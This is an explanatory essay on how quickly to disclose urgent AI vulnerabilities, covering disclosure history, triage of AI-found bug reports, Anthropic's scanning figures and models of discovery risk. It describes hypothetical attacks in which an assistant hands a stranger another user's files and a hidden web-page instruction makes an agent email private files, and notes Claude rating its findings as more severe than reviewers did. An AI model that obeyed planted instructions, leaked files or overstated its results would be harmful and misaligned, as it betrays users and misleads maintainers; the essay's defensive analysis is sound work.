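# Speed versus thoroughness in disclosing urgent AI vulnerabilities

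## What counts as an AI vulnerability and who must act on it

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a security weakness in a computer system, usually first whoever can repair the system and later the public. Most people who work in security accept that order but disagree about how long to wait before telling the public.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds that a company's AI assistant, which can read the documents its users store with it, will give one user's files to a stranger who words a request in a certain way. The researcher tells the company, which replies that a proper fix will take two months and asks the researcher to keep quiet until then. That estimate may be honest, but someone else may find the same trick before the fix is ready, or may already have found it. Publishing now would let thieves learn the trick while it still works, but waiting would leave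 users exposed to a risk that nobody has told them about.

### Flaws in AI systems and flaws that AI finds

The researcher has found a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a weakness that someone can use to make a system do harm or reveal what it should protect. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures since 1988, defines the term more broadly. Its *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) counts any conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a security policy, explicit or implicit. Including implicit policies matters for AI. Probably nobody at the company wrote down which phrasings the assistant must refuse, but the leak is still a violation.

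The leak is an AI-system flaw, meaning a vulnerability in a model, in a product or agent built on it, or in the software that runs it. An AI-found flaw is a vulnerability in ordinary software that a model helped to discover. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have forged certificates and used them to run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The flaw now has a patch (a software change that removes it) and a CVE (a public identifier for the vulnerability).

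Both kinds of vulnerability should be discussed together because the finder faces the same decision with either, and each undermines an assumption of the usual disclosure process.

The usual disclosure process assumes that a vendor makes the affected system and can fix it, but for flaws in AI systems there may be no such party. CERT/CC once published a notice that every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model bit by bit to reduce its errors, is open to inputs crafted to fool it. There was no obvious party to warn first, because the inventors of the method do not run the deployed systems, and outsiders often cannot tell which products contain such a model. Even when the vendors are known, reporting can be laborious. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that companies do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so a researcher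 whose trick works on several companies' models must report it to each of them. Many jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block) end up on social media instead. A vendor that does respond may only make an attack less reliable, as often happens with prompt injection, where text planted in what an AI reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

The usual process also assumes that nobody else will find the flaw while the vendor works on it. This was reasonable when few people were looking, but the blogger jefftk (2026) argues in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* that it no longer is, because many groups now run AI over the same code. The number of reports is also a problem. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight.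 That share somewhat understates the repair work, since patches lag behind reports and Anthropic can miss unannounced fixes. Still, by May some maintainers, who run open-source projects and so act as their vendors, had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

### The life of a vulnerability

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* (CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure) divides the handling of a flaw into phases from discovery to deployment, adapted from an international standard. The table adds an earlier phase, the flaw's introduction, and follows both the leaking assistant and a flaw that an AI model finds in an open-source library through the phases.

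| Step | Who acts | Leaking assistant | Open-source library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Vendor, unknowingly | Engineers connect the assistant to stored files | A maintainer omits a length check |
| Found | Finder | A researcher obtains a stranger's file | A researcher's AI model flags the missing check |
| Reported | Finder, sometimes through a coordinator | The researcher writes to the company | The researcher writes privately to the maintainers |
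| Confirmed | Vendor or coordinator | The company reproduces the leak | The maintainers reproduce the crash |
| Fixed | Vendor | The company changes the product or retrains the model | The maintainers write and test a patch |
| Published | Vendor, finder, coordinator, authority | The company notifies its users | The maintainers issue an advisory with a CVE |
| Installed | Distributor, operator, user | The company updates its own servers | Distributors repackage the patch and operators install it |

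A coordinator, such as CERT/CC, is a go-between that a finder can call in when a vendor does not answer or when many vendors share a flaw. A downstream distributor, such as the maker of a Linux distribution, ships other people's code and has to repackage a patch before its customers can get it. The operator, which CERT/CC calls the "deployer", is whoever runs the affected system, such as a hospital's IT department. Users can seldom repair anything, but they can install updates on their own devices, stop using a feature or delete a file if somebody tells them to. CERT/CC notes that authorities such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can help spread the warning. In some places, the law requires vendors to report to such authorities.

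One organisation can have several of these roles, which affects how quickly a flaw can be fixed. The company behind the assistant is both vendor and operator, so once it has a working fix it can protect every user without asking anyone to do anything. The library maintainers' patch protects a system only once its operator installs it, and the time this takes is the patch gap. A model whose weights people have downloaded is closer to the library than to the assistant, since its maker cannot update other people's copies. The US telecommunications agency NTIA defines exposure as the time from a flaw's discovery until nobody can exploit it any longer, so exposure lasts until operators install the patch, even if it was announced earlier.

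The steps do not always come in the table's order. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* describes a case by six yes-or-no facts: whether the vendor knows, whether a fix is ready, whether the fix is in place, whether the public knows, whether an exploit (working code or instructions for using the flaw) is public, and whether anyone has observed attacks. A fix cannot be ready before the vendor knows of the flaw, or in place before it is ready, so the first three facts have only four possible combinations. The other three can each be yes or no, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible states.

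In the invented case, the vendor knows and the other five answers are "no", as far as anyone can see. The model includes observed attacks and public exploits, but it leaves out privately held exploits because, as CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* explains, outsiders can rarely observe them directly. The researcher and the company would most like to know whether an attacker already has an exploit, but they have to decide without knowing.

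### Silence, coordinated disclosure and full disclosure

A finder can choose to tell nobody. The best reason for silence is that every person who learns of a flaw might leak or misuse it, and where no fix is possible, a warning may help attackers more than it helps users. It is nearly impossible to know whether silence works in practice. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out that data on its outcomes are hard to obtain because the flaws are hidden by definition. Some vendors fix a flaw and tell only their own customers, which is reasonable if they can reach all of them. They usually can't reach everyone who uses open-source software, because anyone may copy it.

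In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor about the flaw privately and publishes later, on an agreed or announced date. This way, the vendor can prepare a fix before attackers know to look for the flaw. The vendor may not use that time, so finders commonly set a disclosure deadline, a date on which they will publish whether or not a fix exists.

Full disclosure means publishing everything at once, often with a proof of concept, which is an exploit that shows the flaw is real. The strongest argument for it, made by the security writer Bruce Schneier in 2007, is economic. A flaw mostly hurts a product's users, not the company that sells it, so the company has little reason to spend money fixing the flaw while it is secret. Publication creates a public-relations problem for the company, which gives it a reason to act.

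Attackers may also know about a flaw before the finder does. Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, wrote that exploits often circulate for months or years before anyone notifies the vendor, and that operators are better off knowing of a danger even if they cannot yet patch it. Rauch is less convincing on the harm that disclosure can cause. He says that a published flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server left millions of machines vulnerable and that relatively few were attacked, but he gives no count. Rauch was also a founder of the company that maintained the main full-disclosure mailing list.

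The economic argument has little force on the first day in the case of the leaking assistant, because the company has answered and promised a fix. The argument about operators and users is stronger, because people who knew of the leak could take their files off the service that night. To do that, they would need only a warning, not the wording of the request that causes the leak.

### Fix, warning, details and exploit code

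Disclosure is therefore better understood as four releases, each of which can be fast or slow: the fix, the warning, the technical details and the exploit code. The company could switch off the assistant's access to stored files this afternoon as a mitigation, a measure that lowers the risk without removing the flaw. It could write to its users within the week, finish the fix in two months, let the researcher explain the flaw some time after that, and ask that the exact request stay private for good. The two months it asked for are for the fix and do not determine when it should warn users.

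CERT/CC has for decades warned people about vulnerabilities without publishing everything it knew about them. Vixie (1994) described how it would announce that a hole existed, with workarounds and pointers to patches, but leave out the details. When it began publishing on a deadline in 2000, it still withheld exploit code, as Government Technology reported at the time. Anthropic has added a way to record a finding publicly without revealing it. For each flaw, it publishes a hash, a short string computed from the full description. Nobody can reconstruct the description from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can check that the two match.

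The separation is never complete. A warning that names the file-access feature also tells attackers where to look, and a good technical explanation gives a skilled reader most of what they need to build an exploit. The patch reveals the most. For example, a program might copy a name into a space meant for 32 characters without checking the name's length. The patch adds a line that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can infer from that line that a longer name will overrun the space on every machine still running the old version. With open-source code, the comparison takes one command. Closed programs have some protection, but researchers have tools that compare compiled versions too. A hosted service such as the assistant is less exposed because outsiders never have the two versions to compare, though they may notice that an old attack has stopped working.

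Linux developers long fixed serious flaws in public without saying they were serious, trusting that nobody would notice the fixes among thousands of other changes. In May 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim handled a Linux flaw this way. According to jefftk, somebody noticed the change, realized what it meant and said so publicly, which ended the secrecy. (Another researcher had reported the same flaw nine hours after Kim did.) The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* instead reports that third parties had independently discovered and published the same class of flaw. A less noticeable patch would help against the first kind of leak but not the second.

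AI makes it easy to read every change as it appears. jefftk gave the public fix to three commercial models and asked each whether it looked like a security patch. All three identified it as one. When given only the changed lines, one model rated this as certain, one as probable and one as improbable. The test shows that such screening is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often it would raise false alarms, because each model was run only once and no harmless changes were included for comparison.

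### From the full-disclosure disputes to fixed deadlines

The modern dispute over disclosure took shape around Bugtraq, an open mailing list for discussing security flaws that started in 1993. According to Schneier, researchers had previously reported flaws privately to software companies, which ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. When researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, he says, the companies called it theoretical, and they released patches only after full details were published. Schneier is a partisan in this dispute, but CERT/CC did move some way in the same direction. In October 2000, it announced that it would publish every vulnerability reported to it after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, though it could publish sooner or later in special circumstances such as active exploitation (CERT/CC, 2000).

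In 2001, after the Code Red and Nimda worms had spread across the internet, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that the security community had given the worms' creators "blueprints" by publishing instructions for exploiting flaws (Culp, 2001). Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, answered that Microsoft was trying to restrict the flow of information about vulnerabilities. A compromise emerged that its supporters called "responsible disclosure" and most people now call coordinated disclosure. It gives the vendor a head start and uses the threat of publication to keep the vendor working on a fix. Fixed deadlines made that threat credible. CERT/CC has kept its 45-day deadline, while 90 days became more common elsewhere.

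By the spring of 2026, some people who receive vulnerability reports had begun to doubt that the head start was worth having. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates such reports for several large open-source projects, described an unending deluge of AI-assisted ones in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026). Stanley was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivially discoverable by others, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set time. Coopersmith (2026), replying on the same mailing list, said the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses seemed to agree. In The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, recalled that a blog post had explained the implications of a recent kernel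 fix within three hours, and called bugs that AI detects "pretty much by definition not secret".

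## Checking a report and judging its urgency

If Torvalds is right about how little stays secret, whoever receives a report of a new flaw may have only days or hours before other people know of it too. The recipient still has to spend some of that time checking whether the report is true. How much proof they need depends on what they plan to do in response. Switching off the leaking assistant's access to stored files is easy to undo, so one convincing demonstration is probably enough. A public warning needs stronger evidence because it is much harder to take back.

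### The first hours

The finder first looks for the right recipient, which for the open-source library means a private address. PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the web, takes reports through a private form. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) asks people not to open a public issue even to hurry a slow answer, because that would reveal the bug before a fix exists. The finder should send a message the same day. It needs only the steps that trigger the flaw and the likely harm, and the full write-up can follow. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic says it will aim to bring in a coordinator after 15 days without a reply instead of 30. Even 15 days is too long if attacks have already begun.

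Someone then has to reproduce the flaw on a system they control. Daubois says the reports that are fastest to handle contain the smallest script that triggers the problem, along with the exact version, operating system and build settings. A crash that appears only on one person's custom build is weak evidence about the software everyone else runs. To test the assistant, the researcher can open two accounts, plant a file in one and try to get it from the other. One file is enough, and reading strangers' files would do harm for little extra evidence. The researcher can leave a polished exploit for later, although a working one saves the vendor time. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, says an engineer can verify such a report right away.

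A finder should not collect child sexual abuse material that a model produces, even as evidence, because possessing or submitting it may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that few gave any guidance about this.

Once the flaw is reproducible, the engineers need to find its root cause. In the library, three neighbouring functions may lack the same length check, and patching only one function would point attackers to the others. In the assistant, either the model is disclosing files it is allowed to read, or the file store never checks whose files the model is requesting. An ordinary permission check in the store would block the request however it was worded, whereas training the model to refuse one wording would leave the others usable. The engineers need a rough answer at once so that they know which part to switch off, and they can finish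 the analysis afterwards.

The vendor should next assess how many systems have the flaw, who can get at it and what an attacker gains. A precise score can wait, but the vendor should quickly establish whether a stranger can use the flaw over the internet without logging in, and whether it affects the default settings. Daubois says reporters most often gloss over the impact, which decides the severity. Describing the impact means stating what input an attacker controls, what kind of application it reaches and what the attacker gains. A label of "critical" is a poor substitute for this description, especially when a model has chosen it. Garrity reports in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic acknowledged Claude had rated its findings as more severe than outside reviewers did.

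The vendor should also check for exploitation in the wild, where attackers use the flaw against real targets. The company behind the assistant can search its logs for sessions in which one user's request opened another user's file. The search may take days, and many companies delete logs on a schedule, so somebody should stop the deletion in the first hour. Finding nothing proves little if the logs are incomplete, and the library's maintainers have no logs to search because other people run their code. Known attacks are rare enough to be a useful signal. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 442 CVEs for flaws that Anthropic had found and reports known exploitation of two. That is a minimum, since many of the CVEs were only months old and attackers hide their work, but a report with evidence of attacks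 should be handled first.

Finally, the vendor should find out who else may know about the flaw. Its first reply should ask the finder whom they have told, whether they plan to publish and whether they used a model that anyone can rent, because the answers help the vendor judge how long the flaw can stay secret. People who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they badly need to know whether a reporter has published or is about to, yet among the forms in the comparison, only CERT/CC's and Google's included that question. The vendor can also search its inbox for other reports of the same flaw. A second report should make the first more urgent, because it shows that at least two people could find the flaw. Garrity found several cases in which a project had apparently released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw, which suggests that someone else had found it first.

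### When an attack works only some of the time

A flawed software library will normally crash every time it opens the finder's file, but a language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request nineteen times and comply on the twentieth. The vendor may also have changed the model or its filters since the finder's test. Longpre and colleagues say a report should give the model, its version, the reporter's location and how they reached the model (website, programming interface or another company's product), to help the vendor repeat the test. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

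Some vendors reject reports because of this variation. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) read the disclosure policies of AI companies and found five instances of vendors excluding AI flaws because they were not reproducible. Meta's policy, for example, rules out results that "cannot consistently be reproduced". This rule filters out odd answers that won't recur, but it could also filter out an attack that works one time in seven. It is better to measure how often an attack succeeds.

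Suppose a researcher hides an instruction in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page emails its user's private files to the researcher's test address in 3 of 20 tries. The best single estimate of the success rate is 15%, but 20 tries is a small sample, so the exact 95% confidence interval (the Clopper-Pearson interval) is wide, running from 3.2% to 37.9%. If the true rate were 3.2%, three or more successes in 20 tries would happen only 2.5% of the time, as would three or fewer if the true rate were 37.9%. The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and the success rate is constant.

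Suppose people run the agent a million times. If every run met the hidden instruction, the interval would imply about 32,000 to 379,000 thefts. In practice, very few runs would meet it. If one run in 10,000 did, 100 runs would be exposed and about 3 to 38 would end in theft. Changing the assumption about exposure changed the estimate by a factor of 10,000, while the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 12. The vendor would therefore learn more about the danger by finding out how often its agent reads pages that strangers can edit than by repeating the attack another 20 times.

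An attacker who can keep trying does not need a high success rate. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 15%, 20 tries give a 96% chance of at least one success. At 3.2%, the low end of the interval, it takes 100 tries to reach the same chance, and a program can make 100 tries in minutes unless the vendor notices and blocks it.

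The same arithmetic shows how easily a vendor can dismiss a real flaw. If the true rate is 5%, a vendor that tries the attack 20 times will see no success at all in 36% of such tests, and may close the report. Twenty failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 14%. Testing a fix has the same problem. The vendor needs about 300 clean tries to show that the rate has fallen below 1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. (These figures assume that the attacker does not change the wording, which attackers do.)

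More testing would narrow the interval, to about 10% to 21% if 30 of 200 tries succeeded. That is worth knowing before the vendor decides how to fix the agent, but the vendor should restrict the agent's access to email first, because every rate between 3.2% and 37.9% is too high for an agent that holds private files and reads pages written by strangers.

### Finding out whose flaw it is

A finder who has measured the rate may still not know whom to tell. Many products run on another company's model, and their makers may not say which one. If the flaw is in the model, the product's maker can add a filter but cannot retrain the model, and other products built on it may have the same flaw. Piao and colleagues recommend that makers of AI applications either forward reports of model flaws to the model's provider or name the AI services they depend on and point researchers to the right policy.

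The flaw may carry over to models from competing companies, because those companies train on similar data with similar methods. The researcher can check by using test accounts to try the same input on a few other models, but this should not delay the first report. If the attack carries over, the other companies need to hear about it soon, since a public fix or warning from one would alert people who want to attack the rest.

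Even within one company, a report can reach the wrong team. Security teams usually deal with unauthorised access, and safety teams with harmful output. When a stranger persuades an assistant to break its rules and hand over a private file, each team could reasonably think the case belongs to the other. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors, including OpenAI, Dropbox and GitHub, that sent AI issues to a separate channel, such as a form or a safety address, and paid no rewards for them. Longpre and colleagues noted that Google's security reporting programme accepted three of the four kinds of prompt attack the company defines and sent content violations elsewhere.

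Piao and colleagues collected the best numbers on how common these difficulties are. They searched bug bounty platforms, company websites and the wider web for the disclosure policies of 264 companies from the market analyst Gartner's lists of AI products. They found some channel for reporting flaws, if only an email address, at 168 companies (64%). Only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms.

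A company whose policy does not mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no mention of AI flaws in its policy but had patched one that let attackers run code through prompt injection. The figures also describe policies up to August 2025, and companies were revising them quickly. Still, a finder in a hurry is worse off without a clear policy. Among policies that mentioned AI, 65% included a response time, compared with 31% of the others. Without one, a finder who has heard nothing for a week cannot tell whether engineers are working on the problem or nobody has opened the message.

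The study also suggests that a report should describe a flaw by its effect on a system. When vendors mentioned flaws described this way, such as access to another customer's data, they accepted them 91% of the time. They accepted prompt injection in 10 of 14 mentions and jailbreaks in only 3 of 11. These are small numbers, but the researcher with the leaking assistant would do well to open with "a stranger can read my files" and use the word "jailbreak" later or not at all.

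Longpre and colleagues argue that vendors can't find all the flaws in their own products. Their argument builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by several of the same researchers. People use general-purpose models in settings that the developers never considered. Outside researchers collectively know more of those settings, have no product to protect and can react quickly to a new problem. Longpre and colleagues also want companies to accept reports of any behaviour that violates a safety or security policy, whether or not an attacker is involved. An obvious objection is that the same few people would then have more reports to read.

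FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, is partly an answer to that objection. They designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Reporters wanted short forms, but recipients wanted detail. The existing forms they compared had between 7 and 53 fields, while FLARE-AI requires 6 and offers up to 30. It first asks whether harm has already happened, whether someone could use the flaw maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, and the answers determine which fields appear. A yes to the last question stops the ordinary submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise the reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once.

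Sending one report to many places would save time when a flaw affects several vendors, but it also gives more people the details. FLARE-AI's designers acknowledge that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, so by default the system keeps no copy, and the reporter chooses who receives one. The designers tested prototypes by having security researchers file reports of real flaws they had found earlier, and fixed what confused the researchers. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads vendors to repair flaws faster.

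### More reports than people to check them

For AI-found flaws in ordinary software, the vendor is usually easier to identify, but it may already have hundreds of reports waiting. The table uses Anthropic's figures to show where reports accumulate, combining its count for 2 November with the May baseline in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

| Anthropic's open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
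|---|---|---|
| Candidates from its models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled between May and November, but the number without one rose from 1,499 to 4,458. The review backlog also grew, because reviewers checked 4,476 candidates in that period while the models produced 14,947 new ones. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog. At the pace of review since May, the 31,590 candidates that no outside reviewer had checked by November would take a little over three years, even if the models found nothing more. Anthropic says that it and its partners have also confirmed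 many bugs that they lack the capacity to report, so some maintainers do not know about confirmed flaws in their software.

The 94.2% confirmation rate is a limited guide to how far maintainers can trust a report. Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic also gives priority to findings that look serious, so the rate may not hold for other findings. Nearly two-thirds of the reports (3,225 of 5,087) went to maintainers without the outside firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

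The number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. VulnCheck, which is scathing about the whole programme, takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. That seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The rise is therefore poor evidence of rediscovery, but it is still bad news for maintainers, because many of the duplicates had already gone out as reports. Removing the duplicates lowered Anthropic's November total, and the May total may include some that nobody had noticed yet, so the trend in the table is approximate.

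Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that human checking has become the bottleneck, so it is offering to send findings straight from the model, without human review, to maintainers who sign up. Professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. According to Pogorelec, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. The results were much worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. VulnCheck reports that of 34 published findings, curl's maintainers decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low severity and had yet to judge 9.

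The two results do not necessarily conflict. The testers assessed only findings rated high or critical, using Anthropic's criteria, while curl's maintainers applied their own view of what an attacker can realistically do. A bug can be real without being a vulnerability in the project that contains it. But maintainers have to spend time establishing that, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

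Daubois writes that PHP's security team, by its own count, issued 15 CVEs between 1 July and mid-October 2026 and closed 106 reports that were not vulnerabilities, repeated something already in the queue or did not reproduce. That is about seven closed reports for each CVE. Someone had to check each report before closing it, and ruling out a crash that does not reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. A bad report therefore takes the team as much work as a good one, even though its sender can now have a model write it with very little effort.

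Checking reports in order of arrival can leave an urgent one waiting for weeks. For example, if a volunteer maintainer has ten hours a week for security and a queue of forty reports that each need two hours, a new report of an actively exploited flaw would wait eight weeks. If the maintainer first spent five minutes skimming every report, they would find the urgent one in under three and a half hours. Skimming works only if reporters state the impact honestly and near the top, which is presumably why Daubois also asks people not to send long and dramatic reports.

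Maintainers can also save time by grouping reports. If ten of the forty reports describe the same missing length check, the maintainer can check them together and write one patch. PHP's team uses a restricted OpenAI model to spot reports with a shared root cause and suggest which to read first. The model also follows a finder's proof of concept through PHP's code to check whether the flaw has the claimed impact. A person still decides every case and must try to reproduce the flaw before the reporter gets an analysis. This protects reporters from a wrong verdict by the model, but an urgent report can still end up at the bottom of the queue if the model ranks it wrongly. Daubois does not say how often that happens.

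Finders can reduce the load on maintainers by spacing out their reports. Anthropic says it agrees on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending a project a large number of findings. The flaws held back stay open, however, and somebody else may find them, so a finder should send the most dangerous ones first and never hold back one that attackers are already using. Finders can also combine reports that share a root cause, which reduces the load without delaying any of them.

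Anthropic also includes a patch or mitigation with its reports where it can. A proposed patch lets the maintainer review a change instead of writing one. It also helps the maintainer check the report, because if applying the patch stops the crash, the finder has probably understood at least part of the cause. The maintainer still has to check whether the change removes the flaw or only stops the finder's demonstration. A patch that rejects one malformed file but leaves the same mistake in neighbouring functions can take up more time than having no patch at all.

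## Weighing more time against earlier publication

After the vendor confirms a flaw, each day before publication gives its engineers more time to prepare a fix but also gives attackers more time to find the flaw. A simple model helps compare these effects and shows what a finder would need to know to choose a publication date.

### The cost of one more day

Suppose the finder publishes everything about the flaw on day T, together with whatever fix exists by then. The expected loss is

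L(T) = (1 − e^(−λT))·S + M(T)

Here λ (lambda) is the daily rate at which attackers find the flaw, and e^(−λT) is the chance that they have not found it by day T. S is the loss if they use it in secret. M(T) is the loss that follows publication, and this loss falls as the vendor prepares a fix.

Waiting one more day adds about λe^(−λT)S to the expected loss. This is the chance that attackers find the flaw that day, multiplied by the damage they would do. The extra day is worthwhile if it lowers M by more than this amount.

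For example, let S be 100 (the unit could be thousands of stolen files). M is 200 on day 0, because publishing then would reveal the flaw to many attackers before anyone had a fix. M falls evenly to 20 by day 10, when the vendor has a tested fix, and stays at 20 because some operators will install it late. The table gives the expected loss for two rates of discovery. The slow rate comes from a study of secret exploits, described below, and the fast one is only an illustration.

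| Day of publication | Attackers find 5.7% of flaws a year | Attackers find 10% of flaws a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.00 | 200.00 |
| 5 | 110.08 | 117.25 |
| 10 | 20.16 | 33.97 |
| 90 | 21.44 | 94.20 |

At either rate, the finder should wait ten days for the fix. At the slow rate, holding the finished fix back until day 90 adds only about 1.3, so the finder could agree to a vendor's request for more time without much worry. At the fast rate, the same delay adds about 60, so the finder should insist on publishing as soon as the fix is ready.

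With these numbers, no rate of discovery by attackers justifies publishing without a fix. Even if attackers were certain to find the flaw, waiting until day 10 would lead to expected harm of at most 120, compared with 200 for publishing on day 0. Looking at the first day alone would suggest publishing immediately if λ is above 0.18, or about a 16% chance of discovery a day, because waiting that day lowers M by 18 but adds 100λ in expected harm.

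Publishing at once can be better than waiting for the fix if secret attacks do more damage. This requires S × (1 − e^(−10λ)) to be more than 180, so S itself must be more than 180. With S at 300, the finder should publish at once if λ is above about 0.092, which corresponds to a 47% chance of discovery within a week.

The threshold also changes if publication does less damage. Suppose the company behind the leaking assistant warned its users on day 0 without giving details, and this led to a loss of 60 instead of 200. With S back at 100, the company should warn users immediately if λ is above about 0.05, a 30% chance a week.

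The model uses the same S whether attackers have the flaw for a day or for two months. With a 10% weekly chance that attackers find the flaw, the expected period of secret use is 0.7 days if the finder publishes on day 10 and 41 days if the finder publishes on day 90. If damage grows with time, withholding a finished fix is therefore even worse than the table indicates. The model also assumes that attackers do not have the flaw on day 0. If attacks have already begun, λ no longer matters, and waiting another day is worthwhile only if it reduces M by more than the damage attackers do that day.

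Three further simplifications make waiting look better than it may be. In the model, the fix arrives on time and works, the threat of publication has no effect on the vendor's speed, and publication is a single event. In practice, the finder can release a warning early and the details later.

Nobody can measure λ, S or M for a single flaw on the day of the decision, but studies of many flaws give a rough idea of which rates are plausible.

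### How soon somebody else finds the flaw

The 5.7% figure comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research institute RAND of 207 exploits from a private group that builds them for customers. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and disclosed. Outsiders disclosed 5.7% of the group's stock in the median year, 0.87% in the median 90-day period, and about 40% over the 14 years studied.

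The same data also support a higher rate. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average, and judged that a constant risk of discovery, which the model above also assumes, fit the data best. Together, these findings imply that outsiders disclose about 13.5% of flaws a year. The estimates probably differ because their average excludes flaws of uncertain status and flaws that vendors accidentally removed while rewriting code. At 13.5% a year, the loss from holding the finished fix until day 90 would be 3.1 instead of 1.3, which is still small.

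Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found much faster rediscovery by counting how often different parties reported the same serious flaw to a vendor. This happened to 12.7% of 2,679 flaws, ranging from 10.8% in the Chrome browser to 21.9% in Android among the larger samples. (An earlier version of the study gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it had counted duplicates that Google's own testing tools generated.)

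The two studies measure different kinds of overlap. Ablon and Bogart compared a private stock of flaws, which its owners had chosen for usefulness in attacks, with what the public later learned. Herr and colleagues compared people who report flaws to vendors, often for a reward, and who may well look in the same places. To estimate λ, we would need to know how often attackers find a flaw that a defender already has, but neither study could see attackers who kept quiet. Herr and colleagues also note that people stop reporting a flaw once a patch exists, so their counts are probably too low. For example, their OpenSSL records miss the overlap on Heartbleed, a famous flaw that two groups found within days of each other, because the project credited only one group.

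Herr and colleagues' data also give reason to doubt that flaws are rediscovered at a constant rate. In Android, 13.9% of flaws had a second report within a month and 20.2% had one within three months. If the first month's pace had continued, the three-month figure would have been about 36%. Some of the slowdown may occur because the count stops when a flaw is patched, but it is also plausible that people find the easy flaws early and the hard ones remain. If so, the first few weeks of waiting are the riskiest, and a flaw that nobody else has reported after a month is somewhat safer to hold than a new one.

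Both studies predate AI models that can search for flaws. In the discussion Stanley started about such models, Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in May 2026 that "maybe a third" of the project's valid security bugs had been reported more than once. Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the Linux company Red Hat, described independent groups using language models and reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo.

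Bagnall did not say how far apart the reports were. If a third of flaws were reported again within 90 days, the rate would be 3.1% a week, and about 29 in every 100 flaws would be reported again while a finished fix was held from day 10 to day 90. If the same share were reported again within only four weeks, the rate would be close to the illustrative 10% a week.

Another participant in Stanley's discussion, who signed as "ROI AI", had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. If a third of reports were duplicates, the chance of having none among twelve would be under 1%, so the Samba rate probably does not apply to every project. But the project may not have checked the reports yet.

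The most extreme case comes from Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare. The Decoder reports that Anand found a flaw that let anyone complete purchases in an online store without paying, and learned that ten people had already reported it within six weeks, or about 0.24 reports a day. If attackers worked at the same rate, they would have a 91% chance of finding such a flaw within ten days. Anand presumably chose the example because it was striking, so it is weak evidence about ordinary flaws. Even in this case, the model supports speeding up the fix, or suspending purchases, before publishing the method.

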